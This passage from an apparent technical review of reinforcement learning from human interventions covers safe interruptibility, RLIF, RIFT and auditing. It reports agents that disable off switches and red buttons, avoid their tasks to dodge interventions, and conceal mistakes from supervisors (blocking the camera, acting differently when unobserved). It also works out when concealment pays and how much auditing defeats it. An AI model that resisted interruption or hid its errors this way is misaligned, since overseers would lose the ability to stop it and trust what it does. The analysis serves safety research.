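This gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for heading to the doorway, so the robot goes there and the supervisor keeps stopping it. The override changes what happens next but not the maximum. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nobody interfered, provided the robot keeps experiencing every action in every state.

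Sarsa, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses one particular next action instead of the maximum:

$$r+\gamma Q(s',a')$$

When a supervisor can override the robot, *a'* can be either of two actions. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the robot executed. The value of the doorway is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 on average, which gives 3.24 for heading there, so the robot does the other job. Virtual Sarsa draws *a'* from the policy, whether or not the robot executes it. Once the policy prefers going through, the target is 9 again and the override doesn't affect the robot's choice.

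An agent trained with Empirical Sarsa responds to overrides only through the states it visits. Its value estimates account for overrides at later steps, but it chooses its current action as if nobody could change it. At the doorway, it would still try to go through. In some environments, training also never converges, because every policy produces values that favour a different policy.

Direct policy optimisation responds most fully to the reward lost through overrides. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variations of a policy and move towards those with the highest total return, without estimating the value of individual actions. When an override lowers the return, any change that prevents it raises the return, so the search can find policies that make fewer mistakes as well as policies that avoid correction.

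Whether an algorithm that learns values responds to overrides depends on whether its update target uses the next action that was actually executed. Classifying the algorithm as on-policy or off-policy does not settle this. Some off-policy learners respond to overrides, and Virtual Sarsa ignores them just as Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy.

Langlois and Everitt compared the four methods in a toy problem where the robot faces a task in simulation or in reality. It can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing it properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the robot acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the robot gets a reward of −3.

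| Learner | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality | Reward when it gets its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves properly | Exploits | 3 |

Each method's policy was the same in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies learned a policy of concealment that would satisfy the supervisor and stop the interventions. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable here despite earning poor reward, because their failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

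They also used two grid tasks that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In one, a supervisor might permanently halt the robot on its way to the goal unless the robot first pressed a button that disabled the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press the button, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. In the other, the robot could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. This time, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did the wrong thing and drank it, because both algorithms ignore changes to the robot's actions, whether a supervisor or damage to the robot causes them.

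These results do not cover every method in use. REINFORCE, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy directly using the rewards it earns, behaved differently from all four methods on another toy problem, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work. Their convergence proofs also assume a table with a separate value for every state and action. A robot that learns from camera images has to generalise with a neural network, so the proofs are only a guide to how it will behave.

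### What the log has to contain

Q-learning ignores overrides only if the data contains the action the robot executed. Suppose the policy proposes driving forward and the supervisor brakes instead. If the log contains "brake", training updates the value of braking and leaves the value of driving forward unchanged. If the log contains "forward", driving forward appears to have stopped the car, so Q-learning takes the override into account as if it were part of the environment.

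A designer can deliberately choose which action to log. Langlois and Everitt note that logging the proposed action would have taught Q-learning to leave the whisky alone. An algorithm could therefore take damage into account when learning but ignore the supervisor's overrides, if the designer can tell the two apart and log them differently. This works only when the override depends on the current state and the action proposed there, so it can't handle a supervisor who simulates the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene. HACO stores both the proposed and the executed action, so it matters which one the value update treats as leading to the next state.

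### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had already shown in 2016 that Q-learning ignores interruptions and that ordinary Sarsa does not. They describe interruptions as temporary changes to the robot's own policy:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\pi(a\mid s)$$

$I(s)$ is the intervention rule, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the robot does during an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that a button press takes effect at time $t$. HG-DAgger's gate is the same formula with $\theta_t=1$ and a person supplying $\pi^{\text{INT}}$.

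A policy is safely interruptible if, for every intervention rule and every $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 gives

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}_t-V^{\pi}_t\bigr]=0$$

$V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy and $V^{\pi}$ is the value of the learned one, both measured from the situations that the interrupted robot reaches and assuming no further interruptions. A weaker version requires only the average gap between the two values to vanish. A robot that has experienced many interruptions should eventually behave as well as if it would never experience another. The warehouse robot would go back to carrying boxes from outside, even when it rains. The definition also rules out seeking interruptions, as some of the simulated cars did when they learned to force takeovers.

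Sarsa needs only a small fix. Safe Sarsa's update uses an action drawn from the uninterrupted policy, which is also the idea behind Virtual Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers could fix methods that search directly over policies as easily.

The weak point for a real robot is $\theta_t$, which describes how often the robot obeys when a person presses the button. It must start below 1 because a robot that always stops at the same doorway never learns what lies beyond it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is $\theta_t=1-c/\log t$, for any positive *c* up to 1. With *c* = 0.1, the robot would ignore about 1.4% of presses after 1,000 steps and still ignore 0.7% after a million. That is harmless in a simulated grid but unacceptable in a car heading for a pedestrian. A designer who insists on a stop that always works gives up part of the guarantee, unless the robot can get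 the missing experience another way, such as in simulation.

### The red button

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) built a gridworld in which a simulated robot receives a reward of 10 for each step on a goal square and −1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated person walks in a loop and sometimes presses a red button, after which remote control moves the robot away from the goal in a random direction. When the person leaves the button, the robot gets control back. The robot can walk to the button and disable it. Training lasts 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

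Without interruptions, the robot went straight to the goal and scored 9,967. When the person started using the button only after training, the robot never disabled it. It had to walk back to the goal after each of 50 presses, so it scored 5,655. When the person used the button during training, the robot learned to take a detour to disable it first, and scored 9,945. The robot lost 11 points for each step it spent away from the goal, so the detour added only two steps and avoided nearly 400.

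The robot used Q-learning, so the interruptions should not have affected what it learned. Riedl and Harrison do not discuss why they did, but their set-up suggests a reason. Remote control changed the robot's position, and training seems to have treated the forced moves as effects of the environment, much as it would with a log of proposed actions. If so, standing on the goal was in fact less valuable while the button worked.

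Their remedy hides the interruption from the robot. When the person presses the button, the robot's sensors and controls switch to a simulation in which it is still on the goal square and earning reward. After the interruption, a copy of the robot that cannot learn walks the physical machine back to the goal before the learning robot regains control. The learning robot scored 9,967 and never disabled the button, although the physical robot spent 263 steps away from the goal. Returning to the goal first matters, because when the robot regained control immediately, it scored 9,758, and in a version with a different button position and no penalty for empty squares, it learned to disable the button every time.

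In a gridworld, the simulation is identical to the real environment. A kitchen robot would need a simulated kitchen that looked identical to the real one through its cameras, ready the moment someone pressed the button.

Truncation might achieve much of this without a simulator. The designer would cut the recording when the person presses the button, use *V*(*s'*) to estimate the reward that would have followed, and start a new recording once the robot has control again. No update would then connect the goal square with the long walk back. Riedl and Harrison consider a related idea, giving the robot extra reward to make up for what it loses, but object that the right amount is hard to calculate. The robot would still have a reason to disable the button if the amount were too small, and would have a reason to seek interruptions if it were too large. Truncation in effect credits the robot with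 *V*(*s'*), so an error in that estimate would cause the same problem.

### Why an indifferent learner does not help RLIF

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written the correct reward for the task. The robot then has nothing to learn from interruptions, and if it learns to avoid them, that is a fault to remove. RLIF has no task reward, so the robot's objective is to avoid interventions.

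RLIF already uses a type of learner that is indifferent to having its actions overridden. As in Virtual Sarsa, its value target uses the next action the current policy would choose, whatever the person did. But this indifference covers only changes to the robot's actions, and RLIF also puts the intervention into the reward, which all of these algorithms are designed to maximise.

In the doorway example, Q-learning valued heading for the doorway at 9 and ignored the supervisor. Suppose the action before each override now receives a penalty of 6, with the penalty placed as in RLIF. The supervisor intervenes 80% of the time, so the average penalty is 4.8 and the value falls to 4.2. The other job is worth 5, so Q-learning now avoids the doorway, just as Empirical Sarsa did. If the intervention penalty were the only reward, as in RLIF, even a tiny penalty would make Q-learning avoid the doorway.

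Truncation does not prevent this either, because it removes only the accidental penalty for ending the episode, not the deliberate one. Pronovost and colleagues were already using truncation and an off-policy algorithm when their lander, trained with RLIF, learned to stay away from the ground.

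## When a robot avoids interventions by avoiding the task

The supervisor stopped the simulated lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. A policy that lands gently and a policy that never comes down both avoid those stops, so RLIF's objective gives them the same score.

Pronovost and colleagues explain this geometrically in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (an earlier version was titled *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*). Their account lets us work out how much an intervention rule leaves undecided and what else could settle it.

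### Describing a policy by how the robot spends its time

An occupancy measure gives a number to every pair of a state and an action. The number is the share of its time that the robot spends taking that action in that state, with early steps counting for more, as they do in a discounted return:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. To get the average reward per step, multiply each share by the reward for that pair and add the results. The average intervention cost works the same way. If φ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the supervisor steps in, the cost is

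$$I(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

Suppose a kitchen robot stands at a counter with an endless supply of glasses. At each step it has the same three options: carry a glass carefully, carry one hastily, or wait. The share of steps it spends on each action describes its behaviour. The three shares add up to 1, so every possible behaviour is a point in a triangle. A robot that always waits is at one corner, and a robot that mixes all three actions is somewhere inside.

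If the supervisor stops every hasty carry and nothing else, the intervention cost equals the share of hasty carries. It is zero along the whole edge between "always carry carefully" and "always wait". Edges and corners of the triangle are both called faces. With more states and actions, the possible behaviours form a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, but the behaviours with the lowest intervention cost still form a face. Minimising interventions selects this face but not a particular point on it.

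When there are several states, the face also excludes some actions that the supervisor never objects to. For example, if entering a bend too fast can leave a car unable to avoid a stop, no intervention-free policy enters that fast. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as long as some policy avoids all interventions, the face contains exactly the behaviours that avoid every excluded action. The robot can therefore learn from interventions which moves are open to it, but not what goal to pursue.

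### Informativeness

How much this matters depends on the intervention rule's informativeness, which is how far it narrows the policies that avoid intervention to ones that do the task well. Suppose a robot has ten states with four actions in each, and no action makes a later intervention unavoidable. The robot then has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies, each choosing one action per state. Only one of these avoids intervention if the supervisor stops every action except the best one in each state, but 786,432 do if the supervisor stops just one bad action in one state.

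A large number of remaining policies does no harm if they are all good. What counts is how much they differ in the true reward $r^*$, which the robot never sees. Write $D_{\min}$ for the face, and suppose that

$$\sup_{d,d'\in D_{\min}}\Bigl|\sum_{s,a}\bigl(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\bigr)r^*(s,a)\Bigr|\le\epsilon$$

Then every behaviour on the face is within ε of the best one there. This follows almost immediately, since the best behaviour is one of those being compared. (It might still be worse than some behaviour that the supervisor wrongly stops.)

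In the kitchen example, suppose a careful carry is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. If the supervisor stops only hasty carries, ε is 1, and a robot that causes no interventions may do all of the task or none of it. Suppose instead that the supervisor also intervenes when the robot waits, and that the robot has two careful routes, worth 1 and 0.97. The face is still an edge containing infinitely many mixtures of the two routes, but ε is only 0.03, so it hardly matters which mixture training finds. The operator of RLIF's real arm was probably close to this case, stepping in whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly.

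When the face is wide, a selection rule has to choose a point on it, and Pronovost and colleagues show that no rule suits every task. Suppose a rule picks the robot that carries carefully 60% of the time and waits 40%. If the task rewards careful carrying, that robot scores 0.4 less than one that always carries. A rule that picks "always carry" fails if the host wants the glasses left on the counter until the guests arrive. The general proof works the same way. Any two different behaviours differ in at least one share, so either rewarding or penalising that share alone makes the rejected behaviour better.

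Some of these rewards define tasks that nobody would set, so a selection rule could still work well for the tasks people care about. But it would need information about those tasks that the interventions do not contain. In RLIF, the choice depends on the starting policy, the demonstrations, the bonus for randomness, and chance.

### A lander that stays in the air

Pronovost and colleagues wanted intervention rules they could describe exactly, so they recorded flights by an expert policy and looked for regions of the state space that the expert never entered. A program then stopped the lander whenever it entered one of those regions. One rule was the limit on vertical speed near the ground, and others restricted different parts of the lander's motion.

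The speed rule covers a dangerous mistake and never interrupts the expert, but a robot can satisfy it perfectly by hovering. The policies that RLIF trained avoided stops by keeping away from the ground instead of doing the task. They also differed a good deal between training runs with the same rule, as we would expect if the objective allows different policies.

Task avoidance can also be partial. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged running body, RLIF's policy moved forward, but slowly and while bouncing up and down.

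A second set of experiments varied informativeness. The simulated supervisor followed a rule much like the one in RLIF's experiments, stopping the lander whenever its action was worth less than the best action by more than a margin *B*. With a smaller margin, the supervisor stops more kinds of poor action, including some that are safe but pointless. Of the three margins tested (5, 3 and 1), RLIF did well only with the most informative, *B* = 1. However, Pronovost and colleagues chose these values by looking at RLIF's performance, so the trend partly reflects that choice and shouldn't count as an independent test of the theory.

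### RIFT: staying close to what the robot already knew

A robot under supervision usually has a prior policy, which it may have learned from demonstrations or in simulation. The prior is imperfect, but a lander that touches down half the time has at least learned that it should go down. Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), the method that Pronovost and colleagues propose, uses the prior to choose among the policies that the interventions leave open. It trains the policy to maximise

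$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right]$$

The first term is RLIF's penalty. The second term, weighted by ω, grows as the new policy π gives more probability to actions that are unlikely under the prior π₀. When ω = 0, the objective is the same as RLIF's.

In the kitchen, suppose the prior carries carefully 50% of the time, carries hastily 40% and waits 10%. Since the choice never changes what comes next, the best policy has a simple form. It multiplies the prior's probability for each action by $e^{-\phi/\omega}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

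| ω | Carries carefully | Carries hastily | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 83% | under 0.01% | 17% |
| 0 (RLIF) | any share | 0% | the rest |

When ω is 100, the robot barely responds to the supervisor. At 0.1, hasty carries have almost disappeared, and careful carrying is still five times as common as waiting, as it was in the prior. At exactly 0, that ratio no longer has any effect. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, in general, the policy approaches the one point on the face that is closest to the prior as ω shrinks towards 0.

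Even here, the robot waits a little more than before, because some of the probability taken from hasty carries goes to waiting. If the prior were 10% careful carries, 20% hasty carries and 70% waiting, the same calculation would have the robot wait 87.5% of the time.

For any positive ω, the best policy under RIFT's objective provably has a lower intervention cost than the prior, unless the prior's cost was already as low as possible. This holds for any prior, including a useless one. A designer who sees interventions fall under RIFT therefore knows that the optimisation worked, but still has to check whether the robot does the task better.

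RIFT doesn't need to know what reward the prior was good at. The objective is the same as one in which each action earns

$$-\phi(s,a)+\omega\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$$

plus a bonus for randomness, so the prior's own probabilities serve as a second reward. An existing algorithm called residual Q-learning can then train the policy.

Getting this to run stably took some care. In one test on the half-cheetah, performance collapsed even with no intervention reward at all, although the policy had started as an exact copy of the prior. Pronovost and colleagues fixed this by replacing the prior's probabilities with a narrow bell curve around its preferred action $a_0$, with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. The penalty for departing from the prior then becomes

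$$\frac{\omega}{2\sigma^2}\lVert a-a_0\rVert^2$$

For the lander, ω is 0.001, which makes the coefficient 0.2. An engine command that differs from the prior's by 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, incurs a penalty of 0.05 per step. Ignoring discounting, twenty such steps add up to the same penalty as one emergency stop.

On the lander, RIFT beat RLIF with every combination of prior and informativeness tested, and the gap was largest when the interventions were least informative. The best ω was higher when the interventions carried less information. Values within a factor of ten of the best one did nearly as well, so ω did not need precise tuning.

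Under the speed rule, RIFT's lander came down and completed the task. Under a rule about horizontal motion, some of its flights crashed, which that rule did nothing to prevent. RIFT has no way to get knowledge that neither the supervisor nor the prior supplies.

### Late stops and false alarms

RIFT also did much better when the supervisor was slow:

| Delay before the stop | RLIF succeeds | RIFT succeeds |
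|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| 16 steps | 39% | 99% |
| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results at the shorter delays have confidence intervals of about ±20 percentage points, so their ranking is unreliable, but its performance clearly collapses at a delay of 32 steps.

RIFT probably does better than RLIF because it starts from a policy that already favors landing, so each stop only has to make some region slightly less attractive. RLIF must learn to fly using only the misplaced penalties. The experiment doesn't test this explanation separately.

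People's delays are also less uniform than the simulated ones. Zhu and colleagues simulated an expert who waited while small errors built up but took over at once when an error was severe. A supervisor like that would put the penalties for the worst mistakes in roughly the right place.

False alarms hurt RIFT more than delays did. Pronovost and colleagues measured them by the chance that a successful flight of typical length would suffer at least one unjustified stop. If the chance of a false alarm at each step is *p* and the flight lasts *T* steps, this is

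$$1-(1-p)^T$$

In a flight of 300 steps, a less than 1% chance of an unjustified stop at each step is enough to interrupt 90% of good flights. At that level, RIFT still succeeded 91% of the time. When unjustified stops interrupted 99% of good flights, it succeeded 61% of the time, about the same as RLIF. An unjustified stop adds a wrong penalty and also ends the flight before the remaining steps can be recorded, which leaves the least data on the last part of a landing.

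### What the prior has to contain

In another experiment, Pronovost and colleagues trained the prior from scratch on the intervention penalty alone. It landed about half the time, much like the priors trained on demonstrations, but RIFT with this prior gave no meaningful improvement over RLIF. The prior's success rate evidently matters less than the source of its knowledge, since a prior trained only on interventions adds no information to them. A designer therefore can't fix a policy trained with RLIF by using it as the prior for RIFT.

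At the usual ω of 0.001, a randomly initialised prior pulled the policy towards meaningless actions, and the policy did worse than with RLIF, which uses no prior.

There is a bound on how much a poorly matched prior can cost. Suppose the reward implied by the prior differs from the true reward by at most ε for every permitted action. In the limit of small ω, the policy's average reward per step falls short of the best permitted policy's by at most

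$$2\epsilon+\log|\mathcal{A}|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With ε = 0.05 and three actions this is 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2, and if true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy could fall that far short anyway. The second term is there because RIFT's policy keeps some randomness. Compared with the best policy that has the same bonus for randomness, the shortfall is at most 0.1. The bound therefore says something useful about the prior's preferences but very little about the final reward.

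### Stops in places where the task happens

Some intervention rules push the robot away from the task more than others. To find out which, Pronovost and colleagues ask how a small penalty changes the policy's distance from the expert, which they write as Ψ. It measures how much the robot's choices differ from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. To a first approximation, penalising interventions reduces Ψ if

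$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\bigl(d^{\pi}(s,a)-d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\bigr)>0$$

In words, the supervisor should tend to step in where the robot spends more time than the expert does.

Suppose a lander spends 6% of its time falling fast near the ground, and the expert never does. If a supervisor stops half of these falls, the sum is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, so the penalty helps. A different supervisor might stop one lander in ten at each step near the ground, however it is flying. If the expert spends 25% of its time near the ground and the lander only 10%, the sum is 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.25) = −0.015. The lander already spends too little time near the ground, and the penalty makes it less like the expert.

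A designer cannot compute the sum exactly without knowing the best policy, but could use recordings of good demonstrations to roughly estimate where an expert would be. If most interventions happen where the demonstrator also spends much of their time, the designer may want to check whether the supervisor is objecting to the robot's mistakes or to the task itself.

The condition applies only to a small adjustment of an existing policy. The speed rule met the condition if the starting policy sometimes fell too fast, because the expert never fell too fast. RIFT landed under that rule but RLIF did not, because nothing keeps RLIF's changes small.

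In another test, Pronovost and colleagues moved the speed limit until it covered part of the expert's descents, and then all of them. RLIF's lander again stayed away from the ground, but RIFT's lander found a way to land that neither the expert nor the prior had shown it. It came down very slowly and, if the first attempt failed, circled back for a second. Since it completed the task this way, slowness and circling alone are poor evidence of task avoidance.

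### Supervisors who object to stalling

If supervisors stepped in whenever a robot stopped making progress, hovering would be penalized as heavily as crashing and the face would be much narrower. There is some hope of this, because participants in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to take over after progress had stalled. The researchers built a model from this finding, measuring progress by how much a competent policy's value function has risen over the last few steps. The model gives a takeover a high probability if the rise is below a set threshold and a low probability otherwise. On data not used to fit it, the model caught 61% of the steps on which people were intervening, against 45% for a model based on the quality of the robot's last action. But only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions, compared with 11% for the other model. Progress was the better predictor,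 and most of what makes a person step in remains unexplained.

The participants also followed a protocol that required them to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Someone told only to prevent damage might watch a motionless robot for a long time without intervening.

A rule about progress also does not quite fit the geometric account, because that account assumes φ depends only on the current state and action. A robot that has paused for one step may be in exactly the same state as one that has stood still for a minute. Unless the state includes some recent history, the value function can only average over the two cases.

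RLIF also failed when supervisors cared about progress. Four people supervised two simulated tasks, for 8,000 and 12,000 steps, and RLIF failed to learn within that budget. Task avoidance may not explain the failure, because a method that rewarded the robot for completing the task and did not penalise interventions also failed.

Software can take over from a person the job of watching for stalling. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a trigger for robot arms that looks for periods when the gripper slows down and makes little progress, then hands control to a recovery policy. In the recorded runs, these periods came during contact or while the arm was adjusting its grasp. The arm was having trouble with the task at those moments, which is another reason not to assume that a slow robot is avoiding the task.

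### Giving the robot a goal

If a designer can write even a crude reward for the task, the robot no longer has to infer its goal from a prior. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) studied emergency stops in robots that have such a reward. In that setting, a stop mainly saves time by cutting off parts of a run from which the robot has little left to learn. The robot needs far less training data, but its final performance is slightly worse.

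Teegavarapu and colleagues go further in their method, Q-OIL, and reward the robot for the steps in which a person is in control. A bonus like that could easily teach a robot to force takeovers, as the simulated cars did. Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions. One learns from the task reward alone. The other, which guides the policy, has the target

$$r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where *b* is the bonus during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Because the future value comes from the first function, the bonus stays on the steps of the correction. With *b* = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a single value function would pass 0.45 back to the action before the takeover, which is often the mistake. With two, that action gets nothing. In a small navigation grid, the version with a single value function spread the bonus over all the squares that the robot had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck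 before reaching the goal.

A real two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts. A method that used the same corrections and task reward without the bonus never succeeded. The experiment didn't test for task avoidance, but it shows that a robot can learn a difficult task from interventions without being penalized for causing them.

### The evidence from physical robots

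All the supervisors and robots in Pronovost and colleagues' experiments were programs. The lander trained for 2.5 million steps. A person would have to supervise it for nearly 70 hours without a break if it took ten actions per second, the rate of the real arm in RLIF.

A limited search of research papers found no physical robot that had learned to stand still, slow down or circle to avoid interventions. Companies may have seen such behaviour in their own tests without publishing it. The nearest physical case is Kahn and colleagues' sidewalk robot, which navigated parked bicycles, dense foliage and sharp turns but controlled only its steering, not its speed.

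This record is not very reassuring, because that robot could not choose to stop, and the lane-following car and RLIF's arm also had little opportunity to avoid their tasks. A fairer test would need a robot that controls its own speed, whose only reward signal is a penalty for interventions, and whose supervisor steps in only when there is danger.

In HACO's experiments, a real person supervised a simulated car that learned to avoid its task. The car received a constant penalty for each takeover and stayed at its starting point. The full HACO method needed about 50 minutes of training, so task avoidance may appear in far fewer steps than the lander's 2.5 million.

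## When the supervisor does not see the mistake

The simulated supervisors in Pronovost and colleagues' main experiments stop every mistake that their rule covers. Human supervisors miss some, and the effect on training depends on which ones. If the misses are unrelated to what the robot is doing, training still favours the right behaviour, though more weakly. But if the robot's behaviour affects how often the person notices mistakes, training can favour the behaviour that best hides them.

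### Misses at random

To test random misses, Pronovost and colleagues had the simulated supervisor fail, with a fixed probability, at each step where a stop was due.

| Due stops missed at each step | RLIF succeeds | RIFT succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 99% |
| 80% | 31% | 99% |
| 95% | 53% | 97% |
| 99% | 20% | 95% |

RLIF's results have confidence intervals of roughly ±20 percentage points, so the order of its middle rows means little. RIFT hardly changes.

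The reason is that a uniform miss rate only scales the cost. If the supervisor misses a share *p* of bad steps whatever the robot is doing, the average penalty for a bad step falls from 1 to 1 − *p*. Every policy's intervention cost shrinks by the same factor, so a policy that used to cost twice as much as another still does. For RIFT, whose objective also contains a penalty *D* for departing from the prior policy, we can take the factor outside:

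$$(1-p)\,I+\omega D=(1-p)\left[I+\frac{\omega}{1-p}\,D\right]$$

Missing 99% of stops therefore has the same effect as multiplying ω by 100. With ω = 0.001, the robot should learn from this supervisor what it would have learned from a perfect one with ω = 0.1. In the earlier example of the robot carrying glasses, ω = 0.1 was still low enough to remove nearly all the hasty carries.

The order of the policies also stays the same for RLIF, but its objective has no prior to guide learning when penalties are rare. RLIF penalizes only one bad step in a hundred, so it probably needs far more experience to learn a value function that distinguishes bad steps from harmless ones.

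The 99% miss rate applies to each step separately, so the simulated supervisor can still catch a long violation. If the robot breaks the rule for 50 steps in a row, the chance of a stop is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. But a human supervisor who glances at their phone can miss all 50 steps at once.

### Misses that depend on how the robot acts

Suppose a kitchen robot has to put glasses on a shelf and can't avoid the task by leaving them where they are. It can place each glass carefully in full view of the person supervising it, or hastily with its arm blocking the person's view. The person steps in whenever they notice a mistake.

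| Per 100 glasses | Careful, in view | Hasty, view blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 10 | 30 |
| Share of mistakes the person notices | 90% | 20% |
| Interventions | 9 | 6 |
| Interventions if the person noticed 50% either way | 5 | 15 |

If each intervention carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty per glass is 0.09 for careful placing and 0.06 for hasty placing, so training favours hasty placing even though it causes three times as many mistakes. A person who noticed only half of the mistakes under each method would teach the robot better, because the average penalty would then be 0.05 for careful placing and 0.15 for hasty placing.

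Hiding mistakes benefits the robot when it reduces the share the person notices by a larger factor than it raises the error rate. Here the hasty method triples the mistakes, so it benefits the robot if the person notices less than 30% of them, a third of 90%.

The advantage of hiding mistakes also depends on careful placing sometimes failing. If careful placing never failed, it would incur no penalty, and even a hiding place where the person noticed nothing could only match it. Concealment is therefore a greater risk on tasks where even the robot's best work contains some mistakes.

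### How much auditing is enough

Someone could inspect some of the glasses afterwards and charge the same cost for each mistake that the supervisor missed. If the audit catches a share *q* of the unnoticed mistakes, the costs per glass become

$$\text{careful: } 0.09+0.01q \qquad\qquad \text{hasty: } 0.06+0.24q$$

The two costs are equal when *q* = 0.03/0.23, or about 13%. Above that, careful placing again has the lower cost. At 20%, for example, its cost is 0.092, compared with 0.108 for the alternative.

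Checking a random 13% of the glasses gets the robot to this point if the inspector never misses a mistake. An inspector who catches only half of the mistakes among the glasses they check has to check 26%, and one who looks from the same angle as the supervisor may find nothing new. The robot also must not be able to tell in advance which glasses the inspector will check.

An off-policy method can still learn from a mistake that is found late. The designer can change the stored step's reward from 0 to −1.

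A larger penalty for mistakes found in an audit would reduce the number of audits needed. If the penalty were five times as large, catching 2.6% of the unnoticed mistakes would be enough. But learning algorithms handle rare, very large penalties poorly. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) could not use a larger penalty with one algorithm because it clipped every reward to +1 or −1.

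The harder problem is that the designer doesn't know the notice rates, because the record leaves out unnoticed mistakes. If the person noticed 5% of the hasty mistakes instead of 20%, the audit would have to catch about 27% of the rest. It makes sense to audit heavily at first to estimate these rates, and to audit less only once they are known.

### What concealment requires

Four conditions together make concealment likely:

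| Condition | In the kitchen | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions lower the return | Each one costs a point | Copying corrections without a penalty |
| The chance of being noticed varies with how the robot acts | The arm can block the view | A second viewpoint |
| The robot's inputs reveal that variation | The robot senses where its arm is | Unpredictable inspections |
| Exploration finds it | The robot tries hasty placing behind its arm often enough | Staying close to a good prior policy |

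The penalty need not be explicit. As with the lane-following car, ending the episode early can lower the return just as well.

The robot also doesn't have to see the person to block their view. If the person always stands at the sink, the robot only needs to know where its own arm is. Blocking one line of sight helps less when the person walks around and the robot can't sense where they are, because they are often somewhere else.

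None of this requires any intent. Hasty placing ends up with the higher estimated value simply because fewer penalties followed it.

### A grasp that only looked right

The case of a simulated robot hand closely resembles the kitchen example. The hand learned by a method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watches pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chooses the better clip in each pair. A neural network learns a reward function that predicts these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward.

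OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth.

This example involved no interventions. The training signal was the evaluators' approval rather than the absence of a penalty, as in RLIF, but the other conditions are the same. The post is evidence that training can lead to this behaviour, but it shows only one animation and gives no figure for how often this happened.

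Christiano and colleagues did allow for human error, but only the uniform kind. They assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. If $\hat P$ is the probability of preferring a clip according to the reward model alone, the adjusted probability is

$$0.9\,\hat P+0.05$$

Even a clearly better clip then wins only 95% of the time. This suits an evaluator who occasionally presses the wrong key, because such errors cancel out over many comparisons. But the errors about the hand all went in the same direction, so more comparisons from the same camera would only have made the reward model more confident that the fake grasp was good.

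Some faults can't be seen on any camera. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques, the twisting forces in the joints, from the standard rewards for several simulated robots because a person watching the robot can't see torque. A supervisor beside a real arm can't see it either, so if the arm strained its motors, the supervisor wouldn't intervene until something overheated or broke.

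### A supervisor who is sometimes away

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small grid to test whether a simulated robot behaves differently when nobody is supervising it. The robot gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A short route crosses a forbidden tile, and a detour avoids it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and subtracts 30 points if the robot steps on the tile. The robot can observe whether the supervisor is there.

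The designers want the robot to take the detour every time, so they keep a hidden score that subtracts the 30 points whether or not anyone is present. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the exact totals:

| Route | Reward, supervisor present | Reward, supervisor absent | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Detour | 41 | 41 | 41 |

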